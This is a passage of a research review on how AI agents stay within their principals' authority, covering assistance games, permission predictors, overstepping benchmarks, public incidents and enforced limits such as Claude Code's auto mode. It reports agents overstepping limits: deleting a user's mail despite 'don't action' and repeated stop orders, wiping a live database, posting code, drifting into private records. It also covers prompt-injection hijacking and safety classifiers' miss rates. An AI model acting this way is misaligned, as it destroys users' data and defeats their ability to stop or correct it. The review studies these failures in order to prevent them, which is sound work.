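The constant β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. She wrote her reward for places without lava, so a reward that penalises lava heavily explains her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore can't learn from her reward whether lava is bad. It then samples plausible rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case score across them. Averaging the rewards instead would remove this caution, since the robot would act as if the average were certain.

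In simulated landscapes where lava covered 5% of the ground, this robot entered lava much less often than the literal one, even without a sensor that identified lava. It did less well when its only information about the ground came from a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled lava as a target.

The instruction "Clean up my inbox" leaves similar gaps. If the principal was thinking of an account with a 30-day trash folder, her instruction doesn't cover permanently deleting mail from a server without one. An agent that read it this way would avoid permanent deletion even though no one had forbidden it. This is about as close as a learned goal comes to an explicit limit.

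The designer still has to choose what counts as zero, because the scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant, and that constant affects which case is worst. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing routes with typical behaviour in the original setting. The method also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and it fails if no reward on the robot's list comes close to the true one. The researchers expected that using it well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

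### How far assistance games have scaled

Solving an assistance game exactly takes an enormous amount of computation, because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor, but experiments still involved only a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks.

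A standard reinforcement-learning method mostly taught the assistant to do nothing, because almost any block it placed early in training was wrong. In AssistanceZero, one part of the neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate possible moves before choosing one. With a simulated builder, it placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

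Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They especially liked how it responded to corrections. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the other excess blocks.

These results address a serious doubt about the approach by showing that an agent can act usefully while uncertain among a vast number of goals. They are weaker evidence about whether it would keep to its authority, because nothing in the house is off limits and the assistant risks little by guessing. It loses one point for each wrong block, and anyone can remove the block. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train language models this way, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task is done, but leave it to future work. The Open-Universe version described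 earlier does use language models, but its tests measured how well agents met users' goals, not whether they deferred.

### What a fixed limit does without

The off-switch game gives an action the same payoff whether the person approved it first or the robot acted without asking. Emily turned out not to mind that her agent deleted her advertisements, and an agent that was sure of this in advance would have had no reason in the game to ask her. A designer could subtract a penalty for acting without permission, but comparisons of outcomes can't show how large that penalty should be. If the designer makes it enormous, the designer has set a limit by hand.

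*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* explicitly ranks deferring to people and keeping the off switch working strictly above the agent's task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in the off-switch game, including versions where the agent and the person have different information. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, the result doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want. It does require the agent's trained behaviour to match the ranking, and reward hacking is a reason to doubt that training alone would achieve this.

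A limit enforced by software outside the model relies on fewer assumptions about the agent. If the mail server refuses every delete command from the agent, it doesn't matter whether the agent has the right goals on its list, states its confidence accurately, understands its principal's mistakes or finds asking worthwhile. Carey's sign error wouldn't matter either, provided the agent had no other way to delete mail. The software still has to work, and whoever sets the limit has to choose the right actions to block.

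In the deletion example, a complete ban is worth 0, which is 0.1 less than letting the agent act alone and 0.7 less than having a perfect reviewer. But acting alone loses its advantage over the ban if the agent's estimate is even slightly too high. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, acting alone is worth 3p − 2, where p is the true chance that the deletion is good. This is negative when p is below two-thirds, so an agent that estimates 0.7 can be too high by only about three percentage points before the ban becomes the better choice. If the true chance is 0.5, the ban prevents an average loss of 0.5 per unsupervised deletion.

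A misplaced ban can block actions the principal wants. If her mailbox is full and new messages are bouncing, an agent that can't delete anything can't fix the problem, however sure it is of what she wants. If she can lift the ban for a specific list of messages, she avoids most of this harm and only has to answer one question. A limit that is too loose is harder to notice, because nobody gets a request to review. For example, a rule that blocks the delete command but lets the agent change how long the server keeps old mail still allows it to destroy the same 2,000 messages.

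## Can an agent tell what it is allowed to do?

Whoever sets an agent's limits has to know what the person it acts for would allow, and an agent with access to mail, files and bank details may need permission for dozens of actions. If software could predict her answers, it could settle most of these requests for her. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed five commercial agents and found that they already tend to offer AI approval as the only alternative to constant prompts.

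### Predicting a person's permissions

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person considered 20 requests, such as booking a flight, and decided which data the assistant could share with which tool. They could choose to always share the data, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it. In a quarter of the requests, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

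The researchers' predictor uses a person's own past decisions and those of similar people. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, processes the person's decisions along with details such as her age range, use of AI and attitude to privacy. A second program finds people who have decided similarly and predicts that she will make the same choices they do. When its confidence in a prediction is high, the program passes that prediction to the language model as an extra example.

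The table shows how the predictor did on questions it had not seen, when it had to decide every request.

| Past decisions available | Correct | Refusals wrongly allowed | Grants wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| From 1 to 4 requests | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| All, from 4 to 16 requests | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

People granted access in about 69% of the decisions in the data, so a program that allowed everything would be right more often than the predictor with no history. It would also hand over all the data that people had refused to share, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety. With a full history, the predictor would wrongly allow about 47 of every 1,000 requests and wrongly deny about 103.

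Small error rates also add up over a task. Suppose the principal would refuse three of an agent's ten requests. If the errors are independent, the predictor has a 39% chance of allowing at least one of those three.

The predictor is more accurate when it can decline to answer. When it decided only the requests it was most confident about, 94.4% of its decisions were correct, but it left 74.1% of requests to the user. Out of 1,000 requests, the user would still have to answer 741, and about 15 of the 259 automatic decisions would be wrong.

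In these data, people allowed or denied actions instead of comparing two courses of action. That is an advantage for learning about permission, because people could reject an action outright.

The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, which left 7,563 decisions from 181 people. When the task needed the data, people chose "always" about 34% of the time, "never" about 11%, and some form of "ask me next time" more than half the time. Because the predictor wasn't trained on that third answer, it can leave a request undecided when its confidence is low, but it can't predict that the user wants to make the decision herself.

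The recorded decisions can also be mistakes. When people wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A predictor that reproduces those answers perfectly will approve the same unnecessary disclosures.

Errors were also most common where people disagreed, often over sensitive data. The predictor was right every time about hobbies but only 59% of the time about payment details, where it mostly denied requests that people would have granted. For one person, who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, it was right 49% of the time. All the requests were hypothetical and concerned sharing data, so the results are weak evidence about whether software could predict whether someone would permit it to delete a mailbox.

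*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether newer models could predict people's privacy choices without seeing their past decisions. Nine models were given information about people's experience with AI, their stated attitudes to privacy and, where available, their demographics, and predicted how 1,000 people had answered questions in five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. This can't be compared with the 66.9% because these questions had at least four possible answers instead of two. Larger models and more reasoning barely helped, and people's stated attitudes were often not the best guide to what they would share. It seems hard to replace a record of someone's past decisions with a description of the person.

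Such a record always has gaps, because nobody rules on every file and every action. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, fill some of them by using the fact that permissions depend on one another. An agent cannot place an order, for example, without adding something to the cart and using a credit card. Their model, PATH, estimates q, the chance that a user would allow an action if she had already allowed everything it requires. It then calculates

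P(allows the action) = q × P(allows each action it requires), multiplied together

Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a user lets the agent read her mail and, if she does, a 0.3 chance that she also lets it delete mail. Multiplying these gives a predicted 0.27 chance that she allows deletion. Calculated this way, the estimate for deletion never exceeds the estimate for reading, but either estimate can still be wrong.

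Cui and colleagues want to predict which actions a user would allow and show them to her as a batch, so that she can approve them together. The prediction determines only what she sees, and she still decides what to allow. Turning her individual past decisions into general rules is riskier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an earlier system, Janus, that did this. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always fit the next.

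### A contract for each task

A permission predictor is useful only if something sends it a request. Emily's agent deleted her advertisements without requesting anything, and Zhang and colleagues, who told her story, wanted to know how often agents do this. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, gives each task a contract with three parts:

- the principal's instruction
- the completion criteria, which are results that count as finishing the job
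- the out-of-authorisation actions, which the agent never sees listed

In one task, the principal wants to know why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the right fix, but exceeds its authority if it posts on the forum from the principal's account. In one run it did post, and published sensitive code.

An AI judge checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it took any action it wasn't authorised to take, so a run can be marked as both complete and overstepping. A person also labelled 100 of the runs, and agreed with the judge on completion in all 100 and on authorisation in 97.

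The team began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to make 286 tasks. In some, the instruction is vague or has two meanings. In others, an old instruction seems to apply but no longer does, the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden one, or a malicious document contains instructions for the agent to break its limits. The team tested four models, GLM 5.3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each attempted every task in three harnesses, with reasoning effort set low and then high, which made 6,864 runs in total.

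Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents overstepped about as often in runs they completed (19.1%) as in those they didn't (19.7%), so a developer couldn't tell from task completion alone whether an agent had kept to its authority.

More reasoning did not help overall. The average rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9% while Claude Sonnet 5 worsened from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning can help an agent notice a boundary, or find reasons to go past it.

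In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction, than under malicious ones (23.5% versus 17.6%). One plausible reason is that developers have trained models to recognise attacks, and a seemingly helpful chance to do more than the principal asked doesn't resemble one. Whether the action would do direct harm made no clear difference (17.9% when it would, 20.8% when it wouldn't).

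The 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use. The tasks come from known failures and put agents under pressure, which raises the rate. But the judge counts only the actions listed in each contract, so it misses any others the principal would have objected to.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. If the sandbox had blocked posting to the forum, no agent could have posted, however badly it misjudged its instructions. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents judge the limits of their authority when no software enforces them. An agent with the same judgement would overstep less often in a product with well-chosen access controls.

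### Does asking the principal keep an agent in bounds?

Agents could contact a simulated principal at any time, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This difference appeared with every model and harness, and its direction is consistent with the theory that an uncertain agent should defer to a person. However, it is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask.

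After the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when the agent had asked. But an agent may be more likely to ask when the boundary is easy to notice, and it might have behaved well on those tasks anyway. The adjustment doesn't account for this, because two tasks in the same field can differ greatly in how obvious their boundaries are.

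Agents that overstepped also often asked too late. In 68% of the runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the principal, the agent asked nothing until after its first unauthorised action. Asking Emily about her inbox after deleting her mail could not have protected her authority over it. The 14.0% rate is for agents that contacted the principal before finishing, including some that had already overstepped, so it is not the rate for agents that asked permission first.

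The simulated principal was also unusually reliable. It refused every forbidden action an agent proposed and never got tired or changed its mind, whereas people in the earlier study of permission prompts approved many of the overreaching actions they saw. Zhang and colleagues say that real principals must be studied before anyone treats the difference as a benefit of asking. A direct test would also have to require the agent to ask just before it acts in a random half of the runs.

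### When nobody has stated the boundary

People who use coding agents rarely list the files that are off limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless-looking jobs with traps, which are actions that the user has not authorised but an eager agent might take. In one job, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to a project. The fifth looks like an old leftover but contains the only copy of the passwords for a live system. In the paper's example, three of the four products deleted that fifth file.

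A run counts as overeager if the agent triggers at least one trap, whether or not it completes the task. The table shows the rates of overeager runs for the three models that the researchers tested in all four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
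| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model was about 25 times as likely to trigger a trap in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asked before continuing. OpenHands also completed about as many jobs as the others, so its caution does not seem to have made it less useful. The rates are probably somewhat too high, because a person who rechecked 50 runs disagreed with about a quarter of the verdicts that a trap had been triggered. All of those disagreements involved one kind of trap.

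OpenHands had a much smaller advantage in AuthorizationBench, where agents overstepped in 18.1% of runs in OpenHands and just under 20% in the other two harnesses. An agent's software can greatly affect how often it oversteps, but the studies used different tasks, models and settings, and one product may not be safer in all of them.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating the boundary helps. They gave agents 76 hand-picked jobs, with and without a paragraph in the prompt on what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never triggered a trap when the paragraph was included, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. The rates for the other two models were both 3.9% with the paragraph, and rose to 15.8% and 21.1% without it.

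In the larger set of jobs, where the files, wording and distractions also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. This smaller figure better represents the average job, but the larger one shows that a written scope can matter a lot on particular jobs. The researchers warn test designers that an agent doesn't have to infer a boundary it can read. A principal might take the same result as a reason to write the boundary down.

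A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), recorded overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it used scenarios designed to elicit that behaviour.

An agent can also expand its authority gradually because more access looks useful. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. The contact details it already has are enough, but it searches private customer records and then a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Each of the 648 tasks in the paper's benchmark has a permitted route and a tempting shortcut like this one. A run counts as drift if the agent makes any of the tool calls listed as violations for that task.

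Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, the most capable models drifted 43% to 61% of the time when they called tools directly. These rates are high partly because a task normally entered the benchmark only if test models had taken a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so its rates don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use.

The agents could usually have avoided the shortcuts, since at least one run finished the job without drifting on 86% of the tasks analysed. But a person who checked 20 of the tasks found the permitted route workable in only 14, so some runs may have been counted as drift when the agent had no good alternative.

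More capable models drifted more in this benchmark, while task completion and overstepping were unrelated in AuthorizationBench. Much of this difference is probably due to which models each group tested. Cao and colleagues included some that completed as few as 27% of tasks, and models that weak have little opportunity to misuse their tools because they can barely use them. Among the six models that completed more than 90%, drift still varied from 43% to 61%.

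When the researchers made one model plan its work before acting, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, mainly because it got less done. Even in the runs where it stayed within its authority, its success rate dropped from 94% to 23%.

The most common kind of drift was collecting more data than the task allowed, often early in the run. Comparing finished emails would not discourage this, because the person choosing between them cannot see which agent read the manager's mailbox.

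### What public incidents count

Agents have overstepped in real mailboxes and files as well as in the invented ones that benchmarks use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure. It classes 261 of them as boundary violations, in which the system did more or reached further than the user had asked. In 44 incidents, some of which may also be among the 261, authority granted for one purpose spread to others.

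Many of these incidents have little to do with agents exceeding their permissions. The collection includes chatbots and image tools, and in one of its boundary violations, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. Only 91 of the 261 incidents involved systems that did substantial work between human decisions. In one of those, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

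The count of cases where authority spread includes 28 such systems. Amazon's Kiro agent, for example, inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took on a bug fix. That let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The software enforced a limit, but whoever configured the agent had given it credentials that passed the check.

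These numbers cannot give a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period. The collection is also incomplete, partly because some cases never became public. The researchers also checked a sample of the records their search had not selected and found that 8.2% should have been included, which suggests that they missed more than 200 incidents.

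Incident reports describe agents that destroyed data after misjudging their authority. A director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her Gmail inbox and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. In another case, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database even though the founder had told it to change nothing.

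Wang and colleagues explain that a prohibition typed into a prompt reaches the agent the same way as every other instruction, and that the agent weighs it against the others. Writing the limit down tells the agent where the boundary is, which helped in the coding tests, but doesn't prevent the agent from crossing it.

### Can an agent learn permission from preferences?

Knowing even a few of someone's past decisions makes it much easier to predict what they would allow. But agents often misjudge their own authority, even when they are good at the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user has asked for. The benchmark results support this recommendation, since success at the requested task did not predict whether an agent stayed within its permissions.

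None of these studies tested whether training on preferences teaches an agent to respect permissions. Wu and colleagues' predictor learned from permissions that were granted or refused, and it never controlled an agent. As with the cheating rates, nobody can tell how much preference training contributed to the benchmark results.

A fair experiment would train three copies of one model on different data. The first would learn from comparisons of finished results, the second from pairs with the same result where only one agent asked before acting, and the third from people's decisions to allow or deny actions. All three would work for real principals on tasks with contracts like those in AuthorizationBench, including forbidden actions that never came up in training. The first copy would probably overstep most, because comparisons of results don't show how much people mind unrequested actions.

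An easier first step would be to use the participants' answers that Wu and colleagues have already released, including the "ask me next time" responses that their predictor left out. A predictor trained on all four answers could learn which decisions people want to make themselves, and an agent could then ask about those even when it was confident that the answer would be yes.

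## How do deployed agents combine fixed limits with learned judgement?

Companies that already sell agents can't wait for that experiment. They set some limits in advance and leave the remaining decisions to a model.

A limit stated in a prompt, such as "delete nothing", works only if the model still has the instruction in its context and follows it, whereas an enforced limit, such as a mail server's refusal of every delete command, holds regardless of the model's output.

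### A stated limit in Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the Meta director who couldn't use her phone to stop an agent, had given it a clear limit. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduced on a software blog, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". Emily had asked her agent for nearly the same thing.

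The instruction had worked on a small "toy" inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue admitted to making a "rookie mistake" by then releasing the agent on her whole inbox. She said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent started deleting mail.

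Yue's screenshots show her telling the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm. It kept running commands, including one it had labelled as trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Compaction may explain why the first instruction failed, but not why the later ones did.

Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her rule. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That conflicts with her explanation, though a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence either way. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent also promised it wouldn't happen again. Like her rule, that promise was a stated limit that another compaction could remove.

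Yue's instruction was unambiguous, so a better estimate of her preferences would not have saved her mail. Permissions that let the agent read messages but not move or delete them would have saved it, because they don't depend on what the model remembers. One incident can't show how often stated limits fail, and written scopes did reduce overstepping in the tests of coding agents. But agents still overstepped in 19.2% of AuthorizationBench runs, where no software blocked them.

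### What software can enforce

The simplest enforced limit is to withhold a tool or an account from the agent. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that permission for one action doesn't carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may still not be allowed to send it to anyone. A developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer and the network.

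These limits are blunt when the agent needs a tool for one purpose but not for another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks each tool call, including its details, against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The to-do list turns out to include posting a summary of recent mail to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The rules then widen to allow reading the 20 latest messages and posting on Slack, and narrow again once the agent has identified the user's Slack account.

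A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the work goes on. A separate program then uses logic rather than judgement to check whether each change would permit any new calls. If it would, someone has to approve it; otherwise it takes effect immediately. In the tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in emails and web pages can hijack an agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without much loss of useful work. In that test, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every wider rule automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

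These results are weaker evidence about overeager agents, because a hijacked agent usually tries something unrelated to the task. On a second benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still worked, mostly because the tools they used closely resembled legitimate ones. An overeager action also tends to look like part of the job. Shi and colleagues accept that a vague request or a mistaken approval can lead to rules that allow too much. If the language model wrongly interpreted "clean up my inbox" as including deletion, Progent would enforce the resulting rules correctly and still allow emails to be deleted.

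In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) try to match an agent's permissions directly to its task. A trusted intermediary passes the user's original words to the server that issues permissions, where a language model decides whether the task needs the tool the agent has requested. The table shows how GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did on new tasks.

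| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% |

An agent that needs three tools and gets two often can't finish its task. El Helou and colleagues measured wrong denials by whole task instead of by single tool, and the rate reached 78% for tasks with three tools. A stronger model would probably do better, but part of the difficulty came from the instructions. In a public dataset where most requests spelled out each action, the same model approved 86% of the tools that three-tool tasks needed.

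Enforced limits also take work to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes are safe, but someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that hand-written rules like Progent's are prone to mistakes. Users who tire of the upkeep may loosen the limits. In June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written their own rules for allowing commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

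A rule can also be enforced correctly and still allow an action the user didn't authorise. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a $500 cap on each payment. If the user asks the agent to send Bob $100, a $400 payment to somebody else is unauthorised but still under the cap. Ordinary permissions have the same weakness. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a permission to read files doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive them or when the task is over. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) notes that whether an action is legitimate can depend on who authorised it and for what purpose. A rule based only on the action can't take account of either.

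Developers can use learned judgement to write better limits and have software enforce them. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) took a model that divides a job among several agents and trained it to give each one narrower access. In an illustrative case about a disputed land boundary, the untrained model gave the agent that analysed satellite images three tools and the whole image folder. The trained model gave it one tool and three files, and the agents still finished the job.

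### Claude Code's auto mode

In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, a model judges actions just before the agent takes them. Claude Code used to ask its user before running commands or changing files, and by March 2026 users were accepting 93% of these requests. People who answer dozens of prompts a day stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Other users had turned the prompts off.

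In auto mode, each action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed permission rules come first. Reading and searching need no further check, and neither do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo. Users' own rules also apply, except for those so broad that the most dangerous commands would never reach the next step.
2. A classifier, which is a second Claude model, examines everything else. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and reasons at more length only about the actions it has flagged.
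3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to asking the user for approval. When the agent is running with no user to ask, it ends the run.

The classifier sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these because an agent might argue persuasively that the user had implicitly agreed to an action. Models trained on human approval have learned to argue persuasively for wrong answers, so the precaution seems sensible. The classifier also performed worse on real overeager actions when it could read the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

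Anthropic wrote the criteria that the classifier applies. They include more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as permanently destroying data, weakening security, sending data to services the user never named, and skipping a review. The classifier then applies a short list of exceptions and checks whether the user authorised the action. It must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

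A user once asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent looked up the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete the ones that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this, because the request was vague, nobody could undo the deletion, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier can block the command without working out which reading is right, because the user never clearly asked for the destructive one.

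The classifier applies written criteria that Anthropic can read and change, and that users can add to. It doesn't estimate how much the user would like each outcome or use comparisons between outcomes to decide, so it is not simply a preference model. Human comparisons may still have shaped the language model it is built on.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an even stricter limit, the hard denial, which covers actions that the classifier should never approve. By default, these include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. An organisation can add its own entries, which hold even when an employee asks for the action. The answer is fixed for these actions, but a model still has to recognise them, so a hard denial offers less certainty than a mail server that refuses to delete anything.

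### How well auto mode works

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran or commissioned all the tests in this table. The first three results date from March 2026 and the others from August. The results come from different versions and kinds of action, so they can't show a trend.

| Test | Who ran it | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
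| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 sessions with a dangerous command | Anthropic, through a research vendor | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks on coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Missed 7% after improvements, 12% before |

The 52 overeager actions are the most relevant to authority, because agents attempted them in real work and employees refused them or reported them later. The classifier missed about nine, but the sample is small, so its true error rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

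In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

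The error rates also reflect Anthropic's choice to accept more missed overeager actions in exchange for fewer interruptions. The quick first decision alone missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, compared with 0.4% for the full system. A false block usually delays the agent by one attempt, whereas a missed deletion may be permanent, so a principal with a valuable mailbox might prefer the stricter setting.

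By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They may reject plans more often because they see fewer of them and because a plan describes the work in terms a person can judge.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to test whether people would notice a dangerous request. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than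 the classifier alone.

People may be more careful with their own files than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. In the earlier study of permission prompts, participants stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw. The commands in Anthropic's study were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with written rules about danger, so its advantage might be smaller with subtler questions of consent. Still, the difference is large. In the earlier deletion example, consulting a reviewer as good as the classifier would add 0.53 to the value of acting alone, over six times as much as consulting the careless reviewer.

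Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

In another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. With all safeguards of this kind turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

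Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions on important live systems, but it announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so the same method will soon cover much more than code.

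### What the companies' written rules leave to judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general rules for their models' behaviour and leave most decisions about ambiguous instructions to the models. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

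The new Spec fixes who may overrule whom. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. The Spec also includes firm safety boundaries. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) notes a new principle that models should cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop them. Yue's agent, which was not necessarily running on an OpenAI model, did not cooperate with an attempt to stop it.

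Within that order, a new part of the Spec covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to infer people's intentions and preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

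Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies even more openly on judgement. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good values to imposing strict rules, and reserve absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme acts, such as helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. The list does not include deleting somebody's mail. For ordinary work, they want Claude to take special care over destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one.

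They also want Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked. To do this, a model has to predict whether a person would refuse, much as the permission predictors did. But here the prediction can only reduce the agent's authority. If the model wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent asks an unnecessary question or leaves something undone, whereas a permission predictor that wrongly predicts consent gives the agent access that the person would have denied.

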